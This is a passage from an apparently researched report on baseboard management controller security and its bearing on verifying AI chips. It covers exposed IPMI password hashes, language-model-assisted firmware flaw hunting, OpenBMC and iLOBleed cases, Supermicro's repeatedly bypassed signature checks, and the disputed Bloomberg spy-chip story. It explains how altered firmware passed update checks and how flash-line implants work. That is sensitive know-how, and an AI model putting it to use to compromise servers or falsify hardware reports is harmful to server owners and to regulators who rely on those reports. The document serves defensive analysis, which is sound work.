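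A separate internet scan gave similar results. BTW Media reports that on May 6, 2026, researchers at Lava found 36,872 public addresses that answered IPMI, of which 24,650, or 67 percent, disclosed at least one password hash. The researchers matched 2,340 responses from named accounts to common passwords.

Some coverage did not distinguish reachable devices from vulnerable ones. Plumb (2026), in *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management*, described all 36,000-plus BMCs as vulnerable to the flaw, but a third of them had not sent a hash.

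Two of Lava's cases involved AI hardware. The researchers worked out the factory passwords of two modern Supermicro systems at an unnamed GPU provider. They did not log in, and they say the company later closed the exposure. Until then, the machines were open to anyone who repeated the work, and it is unknown whether anyone did.

Updating the firmware would not have solved a problem like this. Moore found 694 HPE BMCs, at 84 organizations, that still had their factory passwords, and 269 of these ran the last firmware that HPE released for their generation, iLO 4. Many of these machines have eight-digit passwords, which a single graphics card can guess in seconds once an attacker has the hash. Only one of 4,185 next-generation BMCs still had a factory password that Moore could recover, but the search did not cover HPE's other kind of factory password, which has eight characters drawn from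 both letters and digits.

### Finding flaws with language models

Moore's team relied heavily on language models to find the new flaws. The team collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, unpacked them and translated much of the code back into a form that people and models can read. The models then looked for flaws, helped to reproduce them and drafted reports to the makers. In one month they processed 38 billion tokens, the word fragments the models read and write. About half of the tokens went into measuring how common the flaws were, and 6 percent went into writing exploits.

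The result was 123 confirmed findings in products from 31 vendors, including 9 rated critical and 14 rated high. Not all concern BMCs, since the list includes 11 for Lantronix, which makes remote-access equipment, and 9 for Eaton, which makes power equipment. Moore's team tested on nine physical servers and ran its own code on real hardware. Other findings are based on emulation, in which one computer imitates another.

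The models produced many false leads. The vendor audits raised 620 leads, and the team recorded 396 failed experiments. Moore gives five examples of suspected flaws that turned out not to exist. Three had reached a draft advisory, and two had been sent to a vendor, with caveats.

In a smaller test, eight models examined the same HPE firmware, in which Moore was tracking twelve weaknesses. All eight models found six of them, while two others each appeared in only one model's results. Moore recommends counting how many models agree to filter out noise, but a strict filter of that kind would have discarded those two real findings.

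Some of the flaws the project found were already known. *CVE-2024-38508, an N-day story* (todb, 2026) describes one in Lenovo's BMC firmware that already had a CVE number and let a user gain root, the highest level of access. Finding it again is some evidence that the method works, because other people had confirmed that the flaw the models found was real.

An attacker could run the same search. Most of the firmware is free to download, and *Out of band, out of mind* (Kerner, 2026) reports that runZero has released its scanner as open-source software. This also lets other researchers repeat Moore's measurements, which is useful because runZero, the company that made them, sells a product for finding vulnerable devices.

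### Flaws that need a login

Only four of Moore's attack chains, on firmware from three vendors, start without a login. Most of the 123 findings require a login, and security teams normally treat such flaws as less urgent because the attacker must first obtain a password.

In chip governance, an owner who wants to evade a rule already has the BMC's administrator password. That login is normally not enough to make the BMC report a false temperature or hide an event from an auditor, which requires changing the BMC's own software. The owner can make such changes by exploiting a flaw that gives an administrator root access. Moore lists several flaws of this type in different vendors' web and Redfish software.

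One of the new flaws is in the settings backups of one vendor's BMCs. The backup file has no signature, so someone who restores an altered copy can plant a program that runs every time the BMC starts. Resetting the BMC does not remove it. The signed firmware is unchanged, so an inspector who checked only its signature would miss the program. Moore rates the flaw as medium severity and reproduced it on about four generations of hardware.

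Moore tracked attacks on seven platforms, including NVIDIA's BlueField-3 network card, from the first unauthorized session to control of the host. Combining flaws often gave administrator or root access on the BMC. Moore describes getting from there into the firmware as tough, and reaching the host as tougher still. This account is more cautious than NVIDIA's study, though NVIDIA's team had to defeat only one firmware package.

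### OpenBMC

OpenBMC, the open-source alternative to MegaRAC, is especially relevant to AI because large cloud companies often use it in their custom servers. Moore says it "appears to be the future" of BMC firmware and names Supermicro, Dell, NVIDIA and H3C as companies that build on it. Anyone can inspect its code, but each company that adopts it makes its own version, so, as with MegaRAC, it is hard to get fixes to every machine.

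On September 15, 2026, Moore's company, runZero, disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC's IPMI software. Some let an attacker bypass the login, and others let a user gain higher privileges. In one weakness Moore had presented in August, the login check used a default key, identical in every copy of the software, instead of a key based on the user's password. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists OpenBMC as one of eight affected product families, along with those of Supermicro, HPE, Dell, AMI, Raritan, H3C and Fujitsu. The company is publishing the details in stages to give manufacturers time to prepare fixes.

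In 2021 Google's researchers found a similar flaw in OpenBMC's IPMI login, also with a severity score of 10.0. Moore calls it the only published finding at that level of the protocol between 2013 and the new work. That count looks slightly low, because CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates reports of security flaws, has published a note on two more flaws in how BMC software manages IPMI sessions. Still, few people seem to have examined this code closely in more than a decade, which makes the number of flaws Moore found less surprising.

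Turning IPMI off would not remove every OpenBMC flaw. The pseudonymous researcher binreaper (2026) audited bmcweb, the OpenBMC web server that also handles Redfish, and found four flaws. Three let someone without a login disrupt the service, and the fourth let attackers bypass logins that use certificates instead of passwords.

The researcher reported the four flaws privately on February 23, 2026. An IBM employee who handles OpenBMC's security reports answered the same day. He said 90 days was a normal wait before publication, but suggested not setting a date until the developers had a fix and the affected companies could ask for more time. On April 21 the project fixed two of the flaws in its main code but published an advisory for only one. A server maker that relied on advisories to decide what to update could easily have missed the other fix.

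A paper on OpenBMC by Eclypsium and AMI describes a memory flaw in a small program that helps other machines find the BMC on a network. OpenBMC includes this program by default, so the flaw was in any version whose builder had not deliberately left the program out. The project's fix protects a server only after the server's maker builds it into a new release and the owner installs that release.

Flaws can also appear in one company's products. IBM's *Security Bulletin* describes a flaw in the OpenBMC firmware of its Power servers that let a user with read-only access become an administrator. IBM rated its severity 6.5 out of 10. An owner might give an outside auditor read-only access, and on those servers the auditor could have used it to take control of the BMC. An owner who knew this could reasonably refuse the auditor a login until the fix was installed.

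### iLOBleed

The clearest public case of an attacker staying inside a BMC is iLOBleed, malicious code that attackers put into the BMC's firmware. The code could wipe the host's disks on command. Amnpardaz, an Iranian security company, found it on HPE servers with iLO 4 and reported it in 2021. According to Moore's timeline, it had been there since about 2020.

The implant survived both operating system reinstalls and BMC firmware updates. When an administrator tried to install new firmware, the implant simulated the upgrade, so the update would have appeared successful while the attacker still controlled the machine.

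In a real attack, iLOBleed made a BMC give false information about its own firmware. An auditor of AI chips would have to worry about false reports like this. Nobody has reported that iLOBleed falsified power readings or interfered with a GPU, but code with that much control over a BMC could presumably change other reports too.

iLO 4 is an old generation, though many are still in use. It accounted for 7,816 of the roughly 14,600 HPE BMCs from which Moore collected an administrator's password hash. An AI server bought in the last few years would have a newer BMC, often with a hardware root of trust that should refuse to start altered firmware.

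In 2019 Eclypsium demonstrated an attack called CloudBorne on a cloud service that rents out whole servers. A customer could leave malicious firmware in the BMC, and it would still be there when the next customer rented the server. Eclypsium describes this as a proof of concept, and there is no public evidence that anyone used it on a paying customer. A company that rents a GPU server and wants to protect its model has to trust both the cloud provider and the provider's method of cleaning the BMC between customers.

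The iLOBleed attackers first had to get into someone else's server. An owner who wanted a BMC to return false data could skip that step and install altered firmware with an ordinary administrator login, unless the BMC had a working check of the firmware's signature.

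## Why did Supermicro's firmware checks fail after a patch?

Supermicro's recent BMCs check signatures on new firmware, but between January 2025 and January 2026 Supermicro disclosed three rounds of flaws that let altered firmware pass the check. The fault was in how the BMC decided which parts of a file the signature covered, so altered firmware could pass without a forged signature. Supermicro needed three patches to correct it.

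### How a BMC checks its own firmware

An administrator updates a BMC by uploading a file called a firmware image. Anton Ivanov works at Binarly, a company that sells firmware security products. Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, describes three steps that Supermicro's products broadly share:

1. The BMC takes the public key from the firmware it is already running, and the signature from the new image.
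2. It reads a list, stored in the image, of the regions that Supermicro signed. It joins those regions end to end and computes their hash, also called a digest.
3. It uses the public key to check whether the signature matches the digest. If so, it installs the image.

In symbols, for an image with *n* signed regions:

digest = SHA-512(region 1 ‖ region 2 ‖ … ‖ region *n*)

SHA-512 is a standard hash function, and ‖ means "followed by". Changing a single letter in any of those regions gives a completely different digest, so the old signature no longer matches. The list specifies which regions are signed, because some, such as the space for a server's own settings, are not.

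Here is a small invented image:

| Region | Contents | Signed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The list: "regions 1, 2 and 3 are signed" | Yes |
| 2 | Start-up code | Yes |
| 3 | Operating system | Yes |
| 4 | Settings | No |
| 5 | Empty space | No |

If an attacker alters region 3 and the BMC computes the digest from regions 1, 2 and 3, the digest is wrong and the BMC rejects the image. But the BMC gets the list of regions to include from the same file as the code it is checking. If the attacker can get the BMC to use a false list that points to an untouched copy of the signed data elsewhere in the file, the digest comes out right and the signature is valid, so the BMC installs the image. At the next start, it runs the altered code in region 3, which it never checked.

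Signing the list is not enough, because the BMC has to use the list before it can verify the signature. The BMC needs either its own list, built into its code, or a way to confirm that the list it used is the one the signature covers.

Supermicro had already built the list into the code on at least one board, the X12STL-F. Binarly's *Check Your BMC Firmware Twice* (2025) found that this prevented the attack, but that Supermicro had not turned on the hardware root of trust that the board's BMC chip supports. Someone with physical access could therefore write untrusted firmware directly to the flash chip, and the BMC would run it.

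### Three patches in a year

Alexander Tereshkin of NVIDIA's offensive security team found the first flaw, CVE-2024-10237, and Supermicro disclosed it in January 2025 along with two memory errors in the same code. The January patch restricted where the listed regions could be and which of them could count as signed. But the BMC still searched the image for a list, so an attacker could supply a false one that followed the new rules. Binarly demonstrated this bypass, which became CVE-2025-7937.

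Binarly also looked at the X13SEM-F, a board that uses a different version of the check. Its list has a fixed position, and the checking code runs in a protected environment, separate from the BMC's main operating system. But the contents of the list still came from the uploaded file, so the protected code checked whatever regions the sender had chosen. According to Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025), Supermicro learned of this flaw, CVE-2025-6198, on May 29, 2025, and then released another firmware version that still had it. Supermicro published fixes for both flaws in September.

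Those fixes failed too. On the X12STW-F, the board Binarly used to test the other version of the check, Supermicro added new checks but removed the ones from January. On both that board and the X13SEM-F, the new code checked the list's position but not whether the signature covered that same list. Binarly reported the X13SEM-F bypass on October 16, a month after the patch. The two new flaws, CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007, became public in January 2026 with a third set of patches.

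The third set of patches addresses the cause. The X12STW-F's BMC now checks that the list it reads is the one the signature covers. The X13SEM-F's BMC treats almost the whole image as one signed block, so the list no longer determines which parts are checked. Ivanov reviewed the new code for both boards and concluded that it blocks all attacks of this kind. This is fairly strong evidence because Ivanov's team had broken the previous two patches, but it covers only two boards.

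The first two patches seem to have failed because they blocked only particular false lists, much like the ones researchers had demonstrated, while the BMC still relied on a list it had not verified. Supermicro also had several versions of the check (Binarly found three), so fixing one did not necessarily protect boards that used another.

### What the root of trust checked

CVE-2025-6198 attracted attention mainly because the X13SEM-F has a hardware root of trust. The update check runs only once, before the BMC installs an image, while the root of trust runs at every start and should stop altered firmware that gets past the update check. Binarly still got an altered kernel, the core of the BMC's operating system, to run on the board.

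According to Ivanov, the X13SEM-F verifies only its bootloader, the small program that loads everything else. The altered image had a genuine bootloader, so it passed the root of trust's check, and no later step checked the kernel. Binarly calls this a bypass of the root of trust, which describes the effect fairly, but the hardware worked correctly. Supermicro had set it up to verify only a small part of the firmware, and the rest depended on the update check.

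A report that covered only the bootloader would also look normal to a remote auditor. A BMC's attestation is useful only if it covers the kernel and the programs that produce the sensor readings.

Alex Matrosov, Binarly's chief executive, told SecurityWeek that the findings show "how fragile firmware validation can be, even with supposed hardware-backed security" (*Patch Bypassed for Supermicro Vulnerability Allowing BMC Hack*).

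### Signing keys shared across products

Binarly had an earlier disagreement with Supermicro about the root of trust. Binarly's *Use of RSA test keys for BMC RoT implementation* reports that in 2024 the company found a public key labeled "DO NOT TRUST" in the firmware of a Supermicro server, the R12SPD-R, and of 25 other models, including the X13SEM-F. Engineers use test keys during development and usually guard them less carefully than production keys. Anyone with the matching private key could sign altered firmware that these BMCs would probably accept. Binarly found no sign that the private key had leaked.

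Supermicro declined the report. Matrosov told The Hacker News (2025) that the company said the test key did not matter because the hardware root of trust authenticates the key. Matrosov thinks CVE-2025-6198 proves the company wrong. The vulnerability does at least show that the root of trust on the X13SEM-F is a poor second line of defense, since it did not stop an altered kernel. But it does not make the test key more dangerous unless somebody has the matching private key.

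More broadly, Matrosov worries that Supermicro uses the same signing key for many products, so that "any leak of the signing key will impact the entire ecosystem". Binarly wants the company at least to use different keys for different product lines. Supermicro's *Security Center* describes a 2024 case of exposed keys, called PKfail. Some Supermicro products relied on insecure BIOS keys that AMI had generated and supplied as a reference example.

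The January 2026 firmware for both boards that Ivanov examined still uses the old public key, so older, flawed images still have valid signatures. In 2025, Ivanov could roll the X13SEM-F back from version 01.04.15 to 01.02.33. The new check rejects the older images, but only because their regions are arranged in ways it no longer allows. A new key, or a minimum version stored in fuses, would be a more deliberate barrier to rollback.

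Ivanov also warns that an attacker who already has root access to the X13SEM-F's BMC could potentially skip the new check, because Supermicro put it in the BMC's ordinary operating system instead of the protected environment. Ivanov could not determine why Supermicro did this.

### How serious were the flaws?

Supermicro's bulletins give the same severity score for all the flaws from September 2025 and January 2026:

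| Flaw | Fix announced | Boards and modules listed | Supermicro's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-7937 | September 2025 | 33 | 7.2 |
| CVE-2025-6198 | September 2025 | 98 | 7.2 |
| CVE-2025-12006 | January 2026 | About 40 | 7.2 |
| CVE-2025-12007 | January 2026 | About 85 | 7.2 |

CVE-2024-10237 also has a score of 7.2, according to Tenable's *CVE-2024-10237* (2025). Supermicro's list for that first round has about 100 entries. Binarly scanned its own firmware collection and counted hundreds of affected products, perhaps because it included complete servers as well as boards.

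The Hacker News reported lower scores for the September flaws, 6.6 for CVE-2025-7937 and 6.4 for CVE-2025-6198. The 6.4 score comes from an early version of the official record, which RedGem's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass_CVE-2025-6198* (2025) preserves. That version listed the attack as difficult and dependent on an action by another person. The later version, in GCVE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025), removes both conditions.

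According to every description of the attack, the attacker needs high privileges. For CVE-2024-10237, Binarly says this means administrator rights on either the host or the BMC's web page. Someone without a login could instead trick an administrator into installing the altered image. Binarly recommends comparing a file's hash with the one Supermicro publishes, which protects an honest administrator against that trick.

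An owner who wants to deceive a regulator already has administrator rights, so the severity of these flaws for chip governance is closer to 9.8, the score the formula would give an otherwise identical flaw that required no privileges.

Supermicro says in each bulletin that it knows of no malicious use of the flaws. CISA's assessment of the two September flaws, dated September 20, 2025, also lists no exploitation. GCVE reproduces one conflicting entry, from the service KEVIntel, which marks CVE-2025-7937 as exploited with 70 percent confidence. The entry names no victim and dates from September 25, the day after Binarly announced that it had published a working demonstration, so it may reflect the demonstration and not an attack. Still, Supermicro would be unlikely to hear about owners who had altered the BMCs on their own servers.

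### GPU servers and later advisories

At least one board for AI servers, the H13DSG-OM, had the flaw. Supermicro describes it on its security page as a product for the MI300X, one of AMD's AI GPUs. The board is on Supermicro's September 2025 list for CVE-2025-6198 and its January 2026 list for CVE-2025-12007. Both lists also include two boards with similar names from the next generation, the H14DSG-OM and H14DSG-OD.

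The bulletins list model numbers but not the GPUs each board supports. The affected boards probably include some for NVIDIA's GPUs, because Supermicro is a large maker and the lists cover several generations of its products, but a buyer would have to look up each model to confirm this. Some boards also need an intermediate firmware version before they can take the January 2026 fix, which gives busy operators another reason to delay it.

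Supermicro has disclosed more BMC flaws since then. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-3820* (2026), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a June flaw in the BMC's email service that could let someone with administrator rights run commands on the BMC's underlying system. Lutra Security's *Supermicro SMASH service contain an Arbitrary code execution issue* (2026) covers a July flaw on two X14 boards, with a severity score of 8.8, that lets an attacker with a low-privilege account run code on the BMC. Neither flaw is in the signature check. But on a board where the check runs in the BMC's ordinary operating system, as on the X13SEM-F, a flaw that gave an attacker root access could let them bypass the check.

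### Why the GPU's own check is a separate matter

An H100 doesn't use any of Supermicro's checking code to verify its VBIOS, so these flaws do not help a BMC get altered firmware past the GPU. Similarly, the MI300X on an H13DSG-OM gets its firmware from AMD rather than Supermicro, and Supermicro's bulletins on these flaws concern only the BMC.

GPU makers could make the same design error, though, since any device that accepts a large file with signed and unsigned parts has to determine which parts are signed. NVIDIA's public documents give the order of the H100's checks but not how the chip locates the signed regions. A regulator who planned to rely on those checks could ask NVIDIA whether the locations are fixed in the chip or read from the uploaded file. If they are read from the file, the regulator could also ask what the chip verifies before using them.

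## Were spy chips planted on Supermicro motherboards?

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had hidden tiny chips on Supermicro's server motherboards, and that the chips could take control of the BMC. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it. Nobody appears to have shown one of the chips publicly since then, and Bloomberg does not appear to have corrected or retracted the story.

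An implant of this kind is technically possible, and a few altered boards among many thousands would be hard to find, but neither point is evidence that anyone planted one. On the public evidence, Apple and Amazon probably never found such chips. It is less certain whether anyone tampered with other Supermicro machines in some other way.

### What Bloomberg reported in 2018

The article, "The Big Hack", appeared on October 4. *Cortez Masto, Markey, Brown Demand Answers from Administration* (Office of Senator Cortez Masto, 2018) summarizes its central claim, that China's People's Liberation Army "designed and manufactured" the chips. Contractors in China made nearly all of Supermicro's motherboards. *Apple Calls on Bloomberg to Retract Story* (Fleishman, 2018) says Bloomberg reported that the Chinese military secretly changed the boards' design at the factory so it could add its own chip.

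Some of these boards went into servers from Elemental, a video-compression company that sold to US national security agencies. Amazon bought Elemental in 2015. Bloomberg reported that Amazon learned of the chips around that time, checked its whole network and found more in a Beijing data center. It also reported that Apple found chips in its own servers in 2015 and told the FBI. In all, almost 30 companies had supposedly bought affected equipment.

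According to Bloomberg, the chip was about the size of a grain of rice and worked through the BMC. Once it controlled the BMC, it could interfere with the host's operating system, contact the attackers' computers and send them data such as encryption keys. Bloomberg gave few other technical details.

Bloomberg relied on 17 anonymous sources, including six current and former senior national security officials. In a statement defending the story, it said it had conducted more than 100 interviews over more than a year, and that the 17 had "confirmed the manipulation of hardware and other elements of the attacks". That wording does not show how many of them had seen a chip themselves rather than only heard about one.

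Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security expert whom Bloomberg did name, later cast doubt on the story. He had explained to the reporters how an implant might work in theory. He said on a podcast that the scenario in the article "didn't make sense" and that its details closely matched his hypothetical examples. The reporters may have had only a vague account from their sources and used FitzPatrick's examples to fill it in.

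On October 9 Bloomberg reported another case, this time with a named source. Yossi Appleboum, a security expert, said a large US telecommunications company had found manipulated Supermicro hardware and removed it that August. Data Center Knowledge's *NSA Cyber Official Asks for First-Hand Accounts of Chip Hacking* notes that Appleboum gave Bloomberg documents and analysis. The sourcing is better, but the case concerns a different company and does not confirm the claims about Apple and Amazon.

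### The companies' denials

Apple (2018) said it had never found malicious chips or deliberately planted vulnerabilities in any server, and had never contacted the FBI about such an incident. It also said that about 2,000 Supermicro servers were linked to Topsy, a company it owned, not the 7,000 Bloomberg had reported. Apple added that it was under no gag order, which contradicts the suggestion that the US government had forced it to keep quiet.

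Apple's best guess was that the reporters had confused their story with an incident in 2016, when Apple found an infected driver on a single Supermicro server in one of its labs. Apple had concluded that the infection was accidental. A rumor about that server could have grown into a story about chips as people repeated it, though nobody has shown that this happened.

Steve Schmidt, security chief of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, replied for the company in *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article*. He explained that Amazon had commissioned one outside security review before buying Elemental. The reviewers recommended some fixes but reported no altered chips, and Bloomberg acknowledged that it had never seen their report. Bloomberg had also suggested that Amazon sold its Beijing hardware to get rid of the affected servers. Schmidt called this absurd, because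 the buyer, Sinnet, had owned the data centers from the start and new Chinese rules required the transfer.

Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, asked Bloomberg to retract the story, apparently the first time Apple had publicly made such a request. The head of AWS did the same, according to CRN's *AWS CEO Jassy*.

Krebs on Security (2018) observed that these denials left the companies little room to change their account later. Apple and Amazon are also publicly traded, so a false denial could have led to investor lawsuits. Their denials are therefore strong evidence against Bloomberg's claim that they had found the chips. The denials cannot show that no Supermicro board ever had an implant, because the companies could have missed one.

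### What US and British officials said

Two days after the article appeared, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) said it had no reason to doubt the companies' denials. Reuters' *DHS says no reason to doubt firms’ China hack denials* (2018) reports that the department cited its British partner, the National Cyber Security Centre, which had also backed Apple and Amazon.

Senators questioned US officials under oath on October 10, in a hearing transcribed in the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Threats to the Homeland* (2020). Kirstjen Nielsen, the head of DHS, said the department had no evidence supporting the article but was still looking into it. The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, told the senators to "be careful what you read in this context". Ron Johnson, the committee's chairman, thought the reporting seemed sound and wanted the FBI to say so publicly if the story was false.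 Wray replied that FBI policy was to neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and asked the senators not to infer from his answer that there was one.

Supermicro (2021) lists Wray among the people who rebutted the story, but his answer was more guarded. Dan Coats, then the director of national intelligence, was clearer and said "we've seen no evidence" of such manipulation. The NSA said it was "befuddled" by the story, and one of its cybersecurity officials publicly asked anyone with first-hand knowledge to come forward.

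Nielsen and Coats said they had no evidence for the story, when they could have declined to comment. Their statements count against it, whereas silence would have meant little because intelligence agencies often keep this kind of discovery secret. The statements are weaker evidence than the companies' denials, since Nielsen was speaking six days after publication and the department had not finished looking.

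### The outside inspection

In October 2018 Supermicro hired an investigations firm to examine its boards. That December, Supermicro (2018) told customers that the firm had tested a "representative sample" and found no malicious hardware. The sample included the type of board pictured in the article, boards bought by companies named in it, and more recent products.

Fortune (2018) pointed out that Supermicro did not publish the report or name the firm. Menn (2018), in *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards*, identified the firm as Nardello & Co, citing a person familiar with the work. The same person said that Nardello had also examined software and design files and had found no unauthorized signals leaving the boards, and that customers could ask for more detail.

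Without the report, outsiders cannot tell how many boards the firm tested or how it chose them. The number matters a great deal. Suppose that a share *f* of all boards has an implant, and that inspectors choose *n* boards at random and never overlook one. The chance that they find nothing is

P(find nothing) = (1 − f)ⁿ

| Share of boards with an implant | Chance of finding nothing in 100 boards | Chance of finding nothing in 1,000 boards |
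|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Under 0.01% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% |

If inspectors examined a sample of 100 Supermicro boards and found no implants, that would nearly rule out implants on a tenth of the company's products. But if only one board in 1,000 had an implant, a sample of that size would probably contain none. The inspectors would need to examine about 3,000 boards to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

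These figures are also optimistic, because inspectors can miss things and spies don't choose boards at random. A spy who wanted data from one customer might alter only the boards going to that customer. Nardello tried to allow for this by including models sold to Apple and Amazon, but boards of the same model don't necessarily come from the same batch, or from the servers Bloomberg's sources had in mind. The inspection is therefore better evidence against large-scale tampering than against a small, targeted operation.

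### What changed in the 2021 follow-up

Bloomberg returned to the subject on February 12, 2021, with "The Long Hack", which said that Bloomberg's first article had "only captured part of a larger chain of events". Wccftech reports that the new article drew on more than 50 sources from law enforcement, the military, Congress, intelligence agencies and private companies.

Vumetric (2021), republishing a report from The Register, lists three incidents. In 2010, the Pentagon found that thousands of its computers were sending data about military networks to China. In 2014, Intel discovered that a Chinese hacking group had entered its network through a server that downloaded malware from a supplier's update site. In 2015, the FBI warned several companies. Bloomberg also reported that US officials had kept the attacks quiet to study them and prepare defenses.

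Not all of these incidents involve an added chip. PC Perspective's *Announcing The Supermicro Spy Chip Sequel* (2021) describes the new allegation as code hidden in the spare memory of the chips that hold a server's BIOS. Data Center Dynamics summarizes the Pentagon case as "secret chips" on the motherboards, a different claim. Altering the contents of a chip that belongs on the board is much easier than adding a new one, and an inspector looking for extra parts would not notice the change. The Intel case needed no change to the hardware.

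Supermicro called the article a "mishmash" of old and inaccurate allegations, but acknowledged that an Intel employee had raised a question many years earlier. The company said it could not verify the problem but took steps as a precaution, and had since replaced the old update site with a more secure one. This reply gives some support to the Intel case because it suggests that something prompted the question, but it falls well short of confirming a Chinese attack.

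The other major claim was that the FBI had been investigating people at Supermicro since about 2012. Schneier on Security's *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* (2021) quotes Bloomberg's report, in which fourteen former law enforcement and intelligence officials said the government had looked into China's use of Supermicro products for much of the previous decade. Five of them said agents had used warrants under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to monitor the communications of a small group of Supermicro workers.

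Supermicro said the government had never contacted it about any such investigation. Both accounts could be true, because the FBI would not normally tell a company that agents were secretly watching some of its staff. But an investigation shows only that agents had suspicions, and Bloomberg could not report how this one ended.

*Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions* (Hackett, 2021) points out that Bloomberg did not try to strengthen its earlier claims about Apple and Amazon in the new article, and mentioned the two companies only to note that they had asked for retractions. Hackett also quotes Matt Tait, a security researcher at the University of Texas, who objected to "third- and fourth-hand sourcing" and challenged Bloomberg to publish documents if it had any. The NSA stood by its 2018 comments and told Bloomberg it could not confirm that the new incident had occurred.

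The follow-up is therefore better evidence that US officials distrusted Supermicro's supply chain than that anyone found a spy chip. No government, company or independent researcher appears to have confirmed since then that the chips existed.

### Could such a chip work?

Hardware implants existed before the Bloomberg story, at least as demonstrations. *The Tao of Hardware*, a 2016 paper by FitzPatrick, describes a small device in a router's expansion slot that identifies itself as a disk controller. The router then lets it read and write memory.

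An implant aimed at a BMC could instead attach to the few motherboard wires that connect the BMC to a separate flash chip holding its firmware. The BMC reads its firmware over these wires each time it starts, so the implant could alter some of the data on the way and make the BMC run code that is not in the flash chip.

The security researcher Trammell Hudson built a proof of concept of this type and presented it at a hacker conference in December 2018. *Modchips of the State* describes its capabilities as similar to those in the Bloomberg article and discusses ways to detect such devices. The talk's abstract concludes that such an attack on the hardware supply chain is "definitely possible". An attacker who controlled a BMC could use it to get around the operating system's protections, and could reach it without creating easily recognized network traffic.

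Hudson told the audience that he did not know what was behind the Supermicro story. His demonstration shows that a device on the flash connection can do what Bloomberg described, but not that anyone made such a device in quantity, fitted it into a package the size of a grain of rice and got it through a factory.

Theodore Markettos, a hardware security researcher at the University of Cambridge, tried to work out whether Bloomberg's chip could have done the same. His analysis, *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack* (Light Blue Touchpaper), matched an animation in Bloomberg's article to Supermicro's B1DRi board. That board's BMC is an ASPEED AST2400, the same chip as on the board in the PMFault experiments. The animation showed the implant between the BMC and its flash chip, in a space meant for an optional second flash chip.

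Markettos thought this was "just the right place to compromise the BMC". The pictured part had six pins, enough for four signal wires and two power wires. He also downloaded the board's firmware and saw no sign that the BMC would check a signature before running altered code. He concluded that the story seemed technically plausible, but warned that it contained "few facts, and much supposition" and that the animation might be only an artist's idea.

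Engineers raised several objections in the comments on his article. One pointed out that a chip placed in that space would not be connected to the right wires. Markettos agreed that the attacker would have had to alter the board's layout files, which is more complicated than slipping an extra part onto a production line. Another commenter thought the pictured part looked like an ordinary radio component from a manufacturer's catalog.

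Other commenters asked why spies with access to the factory would not simply load altered firmware onto the flash chip. Markettos answered that buyers usually update the firmware, which would remove the malicious version, whereas an added chip would survive the update. That is an advantage, but an added chip would also leave physical evidence on every board.

ServeTheHome, a site that specializes in server hardware, is more skeptical. Its article *Investigating Implausible Bloomberg Supermicro Stories* argues that Bloomberg's descriptions of what the chip did were not technically coherent. This is compatible with Hudson's result, since an implant of this general type can work even though Bloomberg did not describe its own example in enough detail for engineers to test.

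The same attack should be harder on newer boards with a hardware root of trust, because data altered on the wires should fail the signature check. This protection works only if the check covers all the code the BMC runs, which it did not on Supermicro's X13SEM-F.

### Would anyone have found it?

Supermicro told its customers that its manufacturing process makes secret changes difficult. Its own employees carry out optical, electrical and functional tests at the contractors' sites. The company repeatedly compares boards with their design, and no single employee or contractor has unrestricted access to the whole design. These measures would probably catch a crude addition, but they would be less reliable if the attackers had also altered the design files used for the comparison.

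Buyers have fewer ways to check. Krebs notes that a server motherboard can contain hundreds of chips, any of which could undermine the whole machine, and that looking for deliberate changes is slow and expensive. Most US government efforts to police the supply chain aimed to find counterfeit parts rather than extra ones. Krebs had heard similar allegations about Supermicro earlier in 2018 but could not verify them, despite trying hard.

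Network traffic might also reveal an implant, since stolen data has to go somewhere. Large cloud companies monitor what leaves their networks, and a well-run site keeps its BMCs on a network with no route to the internet. Markettos acknowledged that this part of the story did not fit perfectly, but added that some BMCs can send data through the host's network connection and that some sites block only incoming traffic. An implant meant for sabotage could also send no traffic until somebody used it.

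A company could therefore plausibly have an implant and not know, but Bloomberg reported that several people did know. Once someone has found an altered board, they can easily photograph or X-ray it, and another laboratory can examine the same chip. The security expert Bruce Schneier made this argument within two months of the article, in Schneier on Security's *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (2018). He thought the attack plausible but probably not real, because a photograph would have appeared if spies had altered boards in large numbers. By 2021 he described that disbelief in the past tense and recommended reading Bloomberg's follow-up in full.

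ServeTheHome also points out that none of the 17 sources seems to have produced a photograph, even though some of the servers had supposedly been in places where cameras were allowed. Official secrecy could explain why a government would not release a picture, but it is a weaker explanation for the silence of almost 30 companies, their contractors and anyone who later bought their used servers.

No one has publicly produced one of the alleged chips, and this is a better reason for doubt now than it was in 2018 because people have had much longer to look. It counts most against the original claim that many companies were affected. If an operation altered only a few dozen boards and an intelligence agency then seized them all, there might be nothing left for the public to find, but then the public also has no good reason to believe it happened.

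### Why the BMC is still untrustworthy

The case for treating a BMC as untrusted rests on examples such as iLOBleed, PMFault and the flaws in MegaRAC and in Supermicro's firmware checks, not on the Bloomberg story. In most of these cases, other people can examine the firmware or repeat the experiments, and none of them required anyone to tamper with hardware at a factory.

These attacks give an intruder much the same power as the alleged chip would. Schneier also objected in 2018 that spies had easier and less obvious ways to get into such equipment. The BMC flaws published since then support this objection, because a spy who can log in with a factory password or exploit a known flaw has little reason to redesign a motherboard.

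An owner who wants to evade a rule on AI chips needs a factory implant even less. Even if the BMC's firmware checks worked, the owner could add a device like Hudson's to servers in their own building. The flash chip would still contain genuine firmware, so an inspector who copied and checked its contents would find nothing wrong. Supermicro's factory tests would not detect the device either, because the owner would add it after delivery.

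If Bloomberg was right, contractors at the factory can also turn a BMC against its owner, so a buyer could not trust a new BMC just because nobody had logged in to it yet. A chip-level guarantee that holds even when the BMC is hostile would protect against hostile code from a factory, an intruder or the owner.

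## Which chip-level guarantees survive a compromised management controller?

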